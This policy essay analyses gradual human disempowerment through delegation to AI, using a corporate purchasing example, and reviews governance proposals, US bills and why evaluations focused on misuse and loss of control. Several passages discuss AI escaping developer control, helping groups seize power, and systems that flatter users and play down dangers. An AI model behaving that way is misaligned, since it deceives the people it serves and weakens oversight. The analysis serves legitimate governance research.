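Goemans and colleagues, citing Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), use the term "entity governance" for rules on an organisation's structure, incentives and internal controls. Such rules might require a risk committee, a channel for reporting problems, or official authorisation to operate. Goemans and colleagues include organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so the rules could in principle apply to an insurer or a manufacturer. A law might require each firm to name an executive responsible for the purchases it delegates to AI, and to keep enough trained buyers to take over.

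This would address each firm's dependence on the model, but every firm could comply and still have the same blind spot. Goemans and colleagues concede that company rules work poorly where responsibility is fragmented. They also warn that licensing could protect established firms from competition and that internal controls could become mere paperwork.

Agent governance comes closest to addressing the purchasing problem because it deals with the terms on which people delegate. It includes limits on what an agent may access or do, standard ways for agents to communicate, and a unique identifier for each agent. Chan and co-authors (2025) proposed this kind of shared infrastructure. If payment systems recorded the agent's identifier, the underlying model, and whether a person had approved each order, a regulator could total unreviewed spending across firms and see how much of it depended on one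 model.

A spending limit could also preserve some human review without taking much staff time. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 purchases a month, of which 950 average $200 and 50 average $20,000. If a person must approve anything above $1,000, staff need to review only 5% of the purchases, but these account for about 84% of the money. The limit would do little against fraud that uses many small invoices.

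*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI agents a legal identity through the A-corp, a special kind of corporation with assets and a human owner. It answers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that people could still vote and regulate AI. That answer assumes much of what is in dispute, because Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will also have less political influence once governments no longer need their work.

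Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that run many models, could verify their customers' identities, scan for dangerous content or look for unusual computing patterns. These measures target misuse. A scan for work on dangerous germs would not flag an invoice, and steady purchasing traffic would not look unusual. A cloud provider could count the invoices passing through its machines, but it could not tell whether a manager read the results. Goemans and colleagues note that even for misuse, nobody has examined in depth whether such monitoring is legal, affordable and technically possible.

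Their last proposal, based on work by Bernardi and co-authors, is societal resilience, which means helping communities withstand and recover from harm that other measures fail to prevent. For purchasing, this would include keeping trained buyers and practising work without the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing a gradual loss of control would have to happen after a model leaves its developer. That work includes making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

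Resilience fits the purchasing problem best of these proposals, but it is not obvious who should be responsible for it. A firm that kept spare buyers would bear the whole cost, while some of the benefit would go to its customers and suppliers. Most firms would therefore keep fewer buyers than the economy needs unless a law or a subsidy changed their incentives.

### Oversight and taxes

To counter gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of AI by requiring human oversight of certain key decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. The tax could support people directly and subsidise human work in important sectors. They also suggest strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

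Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI may be only stopgaps. Limits usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the harder firms and countries will try to get around them. A country that required human buyers, for instance, might lose business to one that didn't. They therefore also want research into how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, working in people's interests.

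Compulsory oversight can also fail even when everyone obeys the rule. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), it works only if errors are detectable and the overseer can both spot them and act on them effectively. A buyer who must approve 500 invoices in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If the model makes one mistake in every 1,000 approvals, the buyer will see one about every two days. A fraudulent invoice that exploits the model's blind spot may also look normal to a tired buyer.

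The requirement might still be worthwhile because it would keep buyers employed and familiar with the work, making it easier for firms to manage without the model later. Having people handle a small random sample of purchases from start to finish would serve that purpose better than having them glance at every invoice.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on model use that the seller would add at the point of sale. Unlike a compute threshold, this tax rises with use. At the 3,000 tokens per purchase assumed earlier, a tax of $1 per million tokens would add 0.3 cents to each purchase. If a human review costs $3, the tax would have to reach $1,000 per million tokens to match that. Even then it would not encourage review, because a firm would pay the same tax whether or not it checked the model's answer.

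A small token tax would therefore raise money without changing how much firms delegate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that firms may treat a tax as the price of carrying on as before, which is especially worrying when the harm is irreversible. They may also put their effort into avoiding the tax. The paper still allows for well-targeted taxes that pay for oversight or support the people affected.

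Taxes on AI are also in tension with the argument for them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government funded mainly by AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. A large tax on AI revenue would make public finances more dependent on AI, even if it paid for generous support. Citizens would then depend on the government's goodwill, or on constitutional guarantees that it could not easily remove.

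### The case for concentrating on models

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In rough notes, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the hypothesis rely on either misalignment or a few people concentrating power. If that is right, model testing covers much of the danger, because developers can test whether a model acts against its users' interests and whether it would help someone seize power illegally.

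Davidson's main argument is economic. If AI takes over all paid work, wages disappear, but people still own the companies, land and computers, so the income goes to those owners. Governments could tax it and share it out. Many people might lose influence, but not everyone would. Davidson makes a similar argument about culture, that people with money would still decide what to watch and read even if AI produced all of it.

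Davidson's argument about governments concerns the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they will have honest and extremely capable advisers to warn them that they are about to lose everything through their rivalry. Davidson sees no good reason why they would then continue it, and estimates that the loss of power by all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

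Davidson also questions whether delegation is bad in itself. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might make better decisions on their behalf. In the purchasing case, the firms make fewer mistakes after they delegate. The process also seems less urgent than a sudden takeover because it is gradual, so people could study it as it happened and respond with the help of better AI.

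There are also practical reasons to focus on models. If the developer of the purchasing model finds the blind spot, it can correct the model once and protect every firm that uses it, whereas a regulator working through customers would have to reach millions of them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many prominent demonstrations of systems gains used frontier or near-frontier models, so the model is still an important point of control. Critics could add that new kinds of regulation would spread limited expertise too thinly.

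Slowing frontier development might also slow delegation, since firms can't usefully hand over work that no model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress so that efforts to prevent risks, including serious economic disruption, can keep up. Extra time would help insurers, ministries and regulators as well as AI laboratories.

Davidson's argument is quite persuasive about the most extreme outcome, in which nobody has any power left, but less reassuring about less extreme ones. Davidson accepts that governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may neglect them, and that this could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it. Tests of individual models would not detect the change, because the models would be doing what their owners wanted. The purchasing case requires only a shared blind spot and a shortage of trained buyers, not misalignment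 or a powerful elite.

Davidson also made the strongest case for the opposite view and found it more convincing than expected. In the scenario behind that case, about 20 frontier developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AI systems that don't seek power but serve people imperfectly. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so the warnings leaders need become less common or less believable. Better alignment tests could help, but only if customers wanted the systems that passed them.

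Other writers have debated whether good alignment would be enough if everyone benefited from it. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt proposes giving every person a loyal AI representative that can compete with other AI systems. It would invest their savings, notice threats to their influence and advise them on how to respond. Greenblatt would also require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, within limits that prevent misuse, so these firms could compete to offer the most loyal version.

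Commenters on the proposal replied that governments and corporations would have representatives too, with far more computing power. One asked what a representative could do for a worker who had nothing left to bargain with. Another pointed out that the powerful are not a single group and often obstruct one another, which might leave ordinary people with allies.

A loyal representative might even speed up delegation in the purchasing case. It would advise a finance director to drop human review, because that would save the firm money and reduce its errors. Every other director's representative would correctly give the same advice. To prevent a shortage of buyers, the representatives would have to help the firms agree on a joint plan, such as paying for a shared pool of trained staff.

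Slowing frontier development only affects the delegation of tasks that existing models can't do. It is therefore useful against delegation of difficult work, such as scientific research or corporate strategy, but much less useful against delegation already under way, such as routine purchasing.

The argument that addressing delegation can wait depends on people still being able to reverse it later, which gets harder as firms lose trained staff. It therefore makes sense to start measuring delegation and preserving skills before anyone knows whether stronger action is needed. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue for preparing new forms of governance before model-level governance has clearly failed.

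### Federal proposals in the United States

By late 2026, American politicians and AI companies were debating several proposals for a national AI law. Anthropic's proposals are a useful test because the company publishes its own figures on delegation and its chief executive often warns about economic disruption.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for compulsory testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas.

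In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and slow delegation to AI meets none of these conditions.

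Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised Anthropic's draft bill for making dangerous models too hard to stop, since the Department of Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court. The draft also wouldn't require independent evaluators to have a licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act does. But Hashim thought the draft handled some risks better than the FRONTIER Act, including containment failures and automated AI research.

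One clause could make widespread delegation an obstacle to enforcement. Before blocking a model, the court would have to consider the harm to its developer, its users and the public. If seven in ten firms relied on the model for purchasing, blocking it would do a lot of harm, so their dependence would count in favour of leaving it in use. A judge would be right to take that harm seriously. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from failing to block a model.

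Amodei's November plan is broader. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The government could block a company from releasing a frontier model or using it internally. None of the five concerns how much work customers hand over to AI.

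However, the speed limit would restrict one kind of delegation. It might include a waiting period during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of this kind for models that advance the frontier, however well they perform in tests. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A legislature could adapt the waiting period by requiring firms to keep checking a new system's decisions for its first few months, though a temporary rule would not keep human staff in place for years.

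The proposals that come closest to dealing with delegation in the wider economy are in other parts of Amodei's June essay. They include better official statistics on the jobs that AI displaces, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and insurance for workers who have to accept lower pay. These aim to protect jobs and incomes, but an incentive to retain staff could also help firms keep the purchasing staff they would need if the model failed. A separate proposal would make autonomous weapons answerable to courts, legislation and senior human overseers, possibly through an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel. It is unusually clear about who could take back a delegated decision, but it applies only to military force.

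The political prospects are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of separate Senate negotiations over an AI safety bill. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to play a larger role in reviewing models. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that lawmakers would probably focus on national security and on AI systems that break into financial institutions and governments. Another academic expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

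States might therefore act first on delegation, if federal law allows it. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws on frontier AI, but after criticism, the company promised to rewrite that part. In November, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A state law that required large firms to report their unreviewed purchases would apply regardless of which model they used, so it probably would not count as a law on frontier AI under either approach.

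## Whether the available tools shaped which threats got attention

The federal proposals concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, as do most of the evaluations, company policies and state laws. Nearly all of them omit slow delegation. People may have concentrated on the threats they knew how to test for, or they may have already feared those threats and built tests to match. Something else might explain both the tests and the choice of threats, such as the small number of companies that can train a frontier model.

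### What each explanation predicts

Political scientists have long argued that governing tools affect how people see the problem. Lascoumes and Le Gales (2007) argue that a policy instrument such as a tax, a permit or a census is never neutral, because it carries assumptions about the problem and has effects independent of its official purpose. They describe three such effects. People organise around an instrument, which makes it hard to change (they call this inertia). The instrument also leads people to see the problem in a particular way and to rank its possible causes. For example, recorded crime statistics led police, courts and politicians to accept an account of insecurity that linked young people, violence and immigrant neighbourhoods, and this account was extremely hard to abandon.

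A tool can also come before the problem it is supposed to solve. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) draws on studies of universities to describe organisations with unclear goals and methods, in which there are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". The political scientist John Kingdon made a similar observation about government in 1984. *How Solutions Chase Problems*, by Béland and Howlett, quotes his remark that "advocacy of solutions often precedes the highlighting of problems". It explains this by instrument constituencies, which are networks of academics, consultants, officials and businesses committed to a tool rather than to any particular problem. Researchers who had studied emissions trading proposed the idea. Béland and Howlett add cases from social insurance and pensions, and acknowledge that the evidence is still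 limited.

If the available tools shaped which AI threats got attention, we would expect concern to have been broader before 2023 and narrower once evaluations and thresholds arrived. We would also expect their designers to have preferred dangers that are easy to test, and a neglected danger to have stayed neglected until someone found a way to measure it.

If people chose the tools to address threats they already feared, writing from before the tools existed should focus mostly on the same threats. Designers should have kept addressing those threats even where testing for them was difficult, and a new fear could spread before anyone had a tool for it.

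A common cause would produce other patterns. If the small number of developers explains the choice, the tools should cover dangers that a developer can reduce by itself, including those that are hard to measure. If the skills of the people involved explain it, the threats should match the expertise of the people the designers consulted.

### What researchers feared before 2023

Fears of misuse and of AI systems getting out of control are older than the tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) was about accidents. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field". Capability evaluations for extreme risks, scaling policies and compute thresholds all came later.

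*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives a more detailed picture of opinion in August 2020. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". Researchers disagreed sharply, with at least one respondent giving 70% or more to each scenario. Most respondents thought at least one scenario was quite unlikely.

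One of the five came from the first part of *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In this scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. It describes a slow loss of influence without a sudden coup, but the survey groups it with takeovers by misaligned AI, so it isn't quite the same as gradual disempowerment. The median researcher thought it about as likely as the other named scenarios.

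Opinion was spread widely in 2020, and by 2024 almost every threshold concerned weapons, hacking, persuasion or autonomous AI, which could suggest that the tools narrowed attention. But discussion was already narrower than opinion three years before the tools arrived. The survey records that most discussion at the time was about powerful misaligned systems taking control, while the median respondent gave such scenarios a combined probability of 50%. The respondents were also specialists giving rough guesses, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so their answers are weak evidence of what engineers or legislators thought.

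Some researchers objected to the narrow focus before the tools existed. In the January 2023 essay *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger preferred to talk about structural risk. In the comments, Krueger worried that the word "accident" leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

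| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structural risk | Writing |
| August 2020 | Surveyed researchers spread their probabilities over several scenarios | Opinion |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, organised around uses of AI | Tool |
| January 2023 | Krueger objects to the division into accidents and misuse | Writing |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues propose evaluations for extreme risks and leave out structural risk | Tool |
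| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first scaling policy | Tool |
| October 2023 | The US government adopts a compute threshold | Tool |
| November 2023 | Britain holds a summit on misuse and loss of control | Agenda |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, now with a compute threshold | Tool |
| January 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment* | Writing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, and Shah and colleagues leave out structural risk | Tool and writing |
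| July 2025 | The European Code of Practice makes four risks mandatory | Tool |

The new tools are very unlikely to have first drawn attention to misuse and misalignment, because concern about these threats came before the tools. Shevlane and colleagues proposed new evaluations because the existing ones did not cover what people already feared. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and noted that very few evaluations were aimed at risks of that size.

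Benchmarks, an older tool, may well have encouraged the focus on single models. Machine-learning researchers had relied on them for decades, and people who are used to scoring a program may tend to look for dangers inside it. But benchmarks don't explain why anyone feared biological weapons more than biased hiring, since researchers already had tests for bias.

European officials were also drafting the AI Act, with rules for the uses of AI, well before 2022. If a suitable tool were enough to draw attention to a threat, these rules might have prompted more concern about slow delegation, and there is little sign that they did. This is a weak test, though, because the rules check one application at a time and so don't draw attention to the total amount of delegation either.

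### The authors who left structural risk out

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission. Dafoe co-wrote the 2019 essay about structural risk and the 2026 paper on the limits of model-level governance, as well as the 2023 evaluation paper and Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which both excluded structural risk. The 2023 paper's other co-authors included Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked for their help in 2019; Whittlestone, who has also written about how to define structural risk; and Christiano, who had described the slow scenario in the survey.

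The comments on Krueger's essay are further evidence. Sebastian Farquhar, the evaluation paper's second author, discussed the essay with another reader about four months before the paper appeared, explaining Krueger's view that a catastrophe might come from negligence, which is neither an accident nor misuse. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind plan, wrote that "structural" suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Scott Emmons, another of the plan's authors, asked where the term came from. A reader replied that they had learned it from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, which was in the curriculum of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

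These authors therefore left structural risk out deliberately. The overlap doesn't show why, because someone who understands structural risk might leave it out of a paper on model testing for any of the reasons under discussion. The overlap also isn't evidence about the company staff and legislators who later used the tools, many of whom may never have come across the idea.

Dafoe's career is some evidence that the available tools shaped which threats got attention. In 2019 Dafoe was an Oxford academic who directed a research centre on AI governance and wrote about incentives, institutions and international competition. By 2023 Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind and was writing about what a developer should test. This change of subject after a change of employer is what we would expect if people concentrate on what their own organisation can do. But this is only one career, and Dafoe returned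 to the limits of model-level governance in 2026 while still at Google DeepMind.

### Why designers chose these threats

Holden Karnofsky has given an unusually full account of how the designers of scaling policies chose which threats to address. He worked with METR in 2023 to define these policies and argue for them publicly, then privately encouraged companies to adopt them. He is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

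In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) acknowledges that such commitments don't suit every risk. They work best where prevention is feasible and important. Risks that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and society may do better to notice them and react. Karnofsky also warns that the most important risks are not necessarily the ones "getting attention and analysis today".

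Karnofsky's second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), came three months later and set out criteria for choosing capability thresholds, which it calls tripwires. Karnofsky noted that the companies had given little explanation of how they chose their own thresholds. A good tripwire should have a plausible threat model and the potential for very high damage. One of Karnofsky's benchmarks is a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. The danger should also require difficult safeguards, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

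The remaining criterion is that a tripwire's description has to help people design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run in principle. For biological weapons, this test might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon.

This criterion clearly influenced the entry on persuasion. Karnofsky wrote that one could imagine many dangers from persuasive AI, and chose one that seemed "particularly well-suited to concrete operationalization and evaluation". The tripwire is a dramatic improvement in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured, for example, in votes changed per dollar. Campaign researchers already estimate that figure for television advertisements and canvassing, so an evaluator could compare an AI system with them. A slow change in what a population believes would be much harder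 to evaluate this way.

So ease of testing influenced which version of a threat went on the list more than which threats were listed at all. Karnofsky left out large-scale fraud, for example, even though an AI system's skill at fraud could be tested, because he judged that banks would probably improve their defences after early incidents, before the damage became too great. He also kept hacking on the list while admitting that the case for very high damage was weaker than for some other risks.

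The table compares five dangers according to what the rival explanations treat as important.

| Danger | Feared as a catastrophe before 2023 | Testable in a single model | One developer can do much about it | In company scaling policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Widely | Fairly well | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI escaping control | Widely | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Biased or toxic output | Rarely | Well | Yes | No, other policies cover it |
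| Mass persuasion | By some | Partly | Partly | Companies disagree |
| Slow delegation | By some | No | No | No |

Ease of testing did not decide which threats the companies' policies covered. The policies left out bias, even though Shevlane and colleagues mention that evaluators already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Developers included misalignment, presumably because they feared it, although it is much harder to test for. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that misuse may be easier to evaluate than misalignment, which "may prove intractable".

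The developer's ability to act doesn't explain the whole pattern either. A company can reduce bias in its own model, yet these policies don't cover bias. Prior fear of a catastrophe matches the last column best. The match is unclear only for persuasion and slow delegation, which some researchers feared and others did not, and which one developer can do least about. A reasonable reading is that people chose which dangers to consider based on what they already feared, and that the developer's limited influence then counted against dangers that depend on the rest of society.

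This comparison covers only five dangers, and the labels involve judgement. Persuasion is the most instructive case because OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about it, which shows that having a test did not alone determine whether a company would use it.

### The Bletchley summit

Governments also had to choose which threats to prioritize. The UK's *AI Safety Summit* (September 2023), which introduced the government's forthcoming meeting at Bletchley Park, named two areas of focus: misuse, such as help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

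The document's stated reason for the choice is unrelated to measurement. The UK government acknowledged wider risks, including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and each country's domestic policy could deal with them best. It didn't want to duplicate the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and others. It also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people.

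British officials knew about delegation, since the contents page of the discussion paper that the UK government prepared for the summit lists humans increasingly handing over control under "Loss of control". It also lists labour market disruption. A government summary of the summit records that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. According to the UK government, they also discussed wider effects on society in substance, and some suggested that these might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights.

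The tools may have influenced the agenda less directly. The organisers defined the summit's scope by AI's most dangerous capabilities, and one objective was to find areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models. Anyone who wanted to put delegation on that agenda would have had to describe it as something a frontier model could do. Shevlane and colleagues had published their case for evaluations four months earlier, but a government worried about terrorists and rogue AI might well have chosen the same scope even if nobody had proposed evaluations.

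Critics also suspected that AI companies promoted the idea of frontier AI to delay regulation and keep it away from their current products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in July 2023 that the term "frontier model" excluded existing models from "governance, regulation, and attention". The government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.

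Lascoumes and Le Gales would take this suspicion seriously because they expect the most powerful actors to support the instruments that suit them. Companies did have an interest in rules about future models, which could explain an emphasis on the frontier. But it doesn't explain why the list included weapons and rogue AI, which don't make the companies' product look good. The critics were also inferring a motive from who benefited, which is weaker evidence than a company's internal records would be.

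Other governments singled out similar threats. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that biosecurity stood out as a common focus of international efforts. Karnofsky points out that President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, described dangerous models as ones that could help non-experts make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. In a joint declaration, 29 countries said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

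This agreement came within about six months of the evaluation paper and only weeks after the first scaling policy. Governments had worried about biological weapons and hacking for decades and already employed experts on both. They seem more likely to have recognised familiar dangers than to have been persuaded by a few new documents.

Funding is harder to interpret because a single programme doesn't show how the total was divided. The UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants opened three months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so at least one government body was already willing to fund work beyond the model. A good test would need yearly counts of grants and papers by topic. A sharp fall in structural risk's share after May 2023 would support the idea that tools directed attention, but if the share was already small in 2020, that would suggest the tools arrived too late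 to have caused it.

Counting which threats the tools cover can't show whether the tools shaped which threats got attention. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that, as far as he knew, all major efforts to set thresholds or test for dangerous capabilities dealt with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy or similar categories. That shows how uniform the tools had become, but they would have been just as uniform if their designers had all started with the same fears.

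### A few companies and the experts around them

According to Goemans and colleagues, model-level governance developed as it did because only a few companies could afford to train frontier models. Those companies became "the primary node for safety efforts", so they wrote frameworks for assessing models before release, and many regulators also concentrated on release decisions.

On this account, policymakers were encouraged to choose model-level tools, and to focus on threats that developers could address, because there were so few developers. An official who wants to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack can meet with the few developers who need to act, while one who wants to change how firms delegate purchasing would have to reach millions of finance directors. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan partly because developers are poorly placed to address them.

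Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments could also win political support both from people who thought dangerous capabilities were imminent and from people who thought they might never arrive, because the second group would expect to do little more than run some tests. A similar compromise over delegation is hard to imagine, because a firm already saving money with AI would have to give something up immediately.

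In the comments on the 2023 essay, Krueger also gave a reason to concentrate on the most extreme outcomes, saying that discussing lesser misuse of AI "easily becomes too political", which makes it harder to coordinate. Questions about who loses influence when firms automate are political almost from the start, and this might have discouraged people from raising them even if they could measure the answer well.

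The skills of the people involved probably mattered too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed in 2019 that people concerned with misuse consulted experts in fields such as biotechnology, while people concerned with accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. They wanted social scientists and historians involved too, because these scholars study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. With a few exceptions, especially in economics, social scientists had been slow to take an interest.

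Karnofsky consulted a similar group for his list of tripwires: company teams working on thresholds, the American and British AI safety institutes, and specialists in the relevant dangers. A biosecurity expert can describe which steps of making a weapon are hardest, and an evaluator can turn those steps into a test. Karnofsky doesn't mention consulting anyone whose job was to study the long-term effects of automation on institutions, though he may have done so.

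But lack of skill can't be the main reason. Zwetsloot and Dafoe both trained as political scientists, and Dafoe helped write the evaluation paper. Krueger and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, are machine-learning researchers, yet that paper is largely about economics and politics. Skills may have had more effect on how quickly people could turn a worry into a usable proposal than on what they worried about.

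The explanation based on developers' reach has better support than the one based on skills, because participants on both sides of the debate say reach mattered. It explains well why tools aimed at developers leave out delegation, but it explains less about why so many people concerned with AI chose to work through developers in the first place. They probably did so in part because they feared misaligned and misused models.

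### Whether the tools kept attention in place

The available tools may have helped keep attention on these threats, even if they didn't first draw it there. Lascoumes and Le Gales describe this inertia, and it has more support than the claim that the tools drew the attention initially.

Scaling policies created jobs at AI companies. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the level 3 requirements in time. A company that has hired biologists to write weapons tests has people who will notice new biological dangers and argue for better tests, but it has no equivalent staff for delegation. Government institutes and outside testers also built up expertise in evaluations. Together, these groups and the company staff resemble an instrument constituency, except that many of them, including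 Karnofsky, adopted the tool because of particular dangers and write frankly about its limits.

Karnofsky suggested that anyone could help by asking companies questions such as "Are you thinking of adding evals for risk X?" This is close to what Cohen, March and Olsen meant by a solution looking for issues. People can propose new dangers for the framework this way, but only as capabilities that an evaluation can detect. Harmful manipulation fits that form better than gradual delegation to AI does.

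The way risks are classified can also affect which ones get attention. Shah and colleagues sort dangers by the kind of remedy they need, so that the same techniques can address all the dangers in a group. This helps with planning technical work, but it also puts many unrelated problems, from arms races to delegation, under structural risks because they lack a common technical remedy. A research manager can assign a team to misuse or misalignment much more easily than to such a mixed group.

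The laws then made some of these choices harder to revise, because California's yearly review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which New York now shares. Company lawyers have a legal reason to pay particular attention to the harms in that definition.

However, the tools have not completely determined which threats get attention. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warned that a narrow focus on "direct causation" might miss indirect causes of a catastrophe. By 2026, Anthropic had dropped the direct-causation limit from its own definition, and Raman and colleagues had added cumulative effects to their recommendations. Both changes allowed structural risk to be considered, but neither produced a threshold for delegation.

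*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, includes structural risks among the main categories of AI risk. It connects them with measures such as clearer boundaries of responsibility, public participation, AI literacy and knowledge sharing. For critical systems, it recommends independent verification, anomaly detection and emergency response, which are much more specific measures.

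*Gradual Disempowerment* is the best test of how much attention a threat can get without a tool to measure it. When Kulveit and colleagues published it in January 2025, they offered no new measurement, only a list of indicators that others might develop. The idea still drew proposals, criticism and news coverage, and a measurement came a year later, in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. That order is hard to reconcile with the view that people only attend to what they can already measure.

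But writers and researchers can shift their attention more easily than organisations can. Someone can write an essay about delegation in a week. To add delegation to a scaling policy, a company needs a threshold, a test, staff and a decision about what to do when a model crosses the threshold. Nearly two years after the paper appeared, none of the three company policies compared earlier had a threshold for slow delegation. Inertia would explain this, but so would the fact that a developer can do little about delegation on its own, and the delay alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

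A new official statistic could help test whether the available tools shape which threats get attention. Suppose a statistical office began publishing the share of business purchases that nobody reviews, and the first figure showed no unusual change. If companies and legislators then started discussing delegation much more than before, the most likely reason would be that they now had a number to discuss. If they ignored the figure until a large fraud or outage frightened them, fear would better explain their attention.
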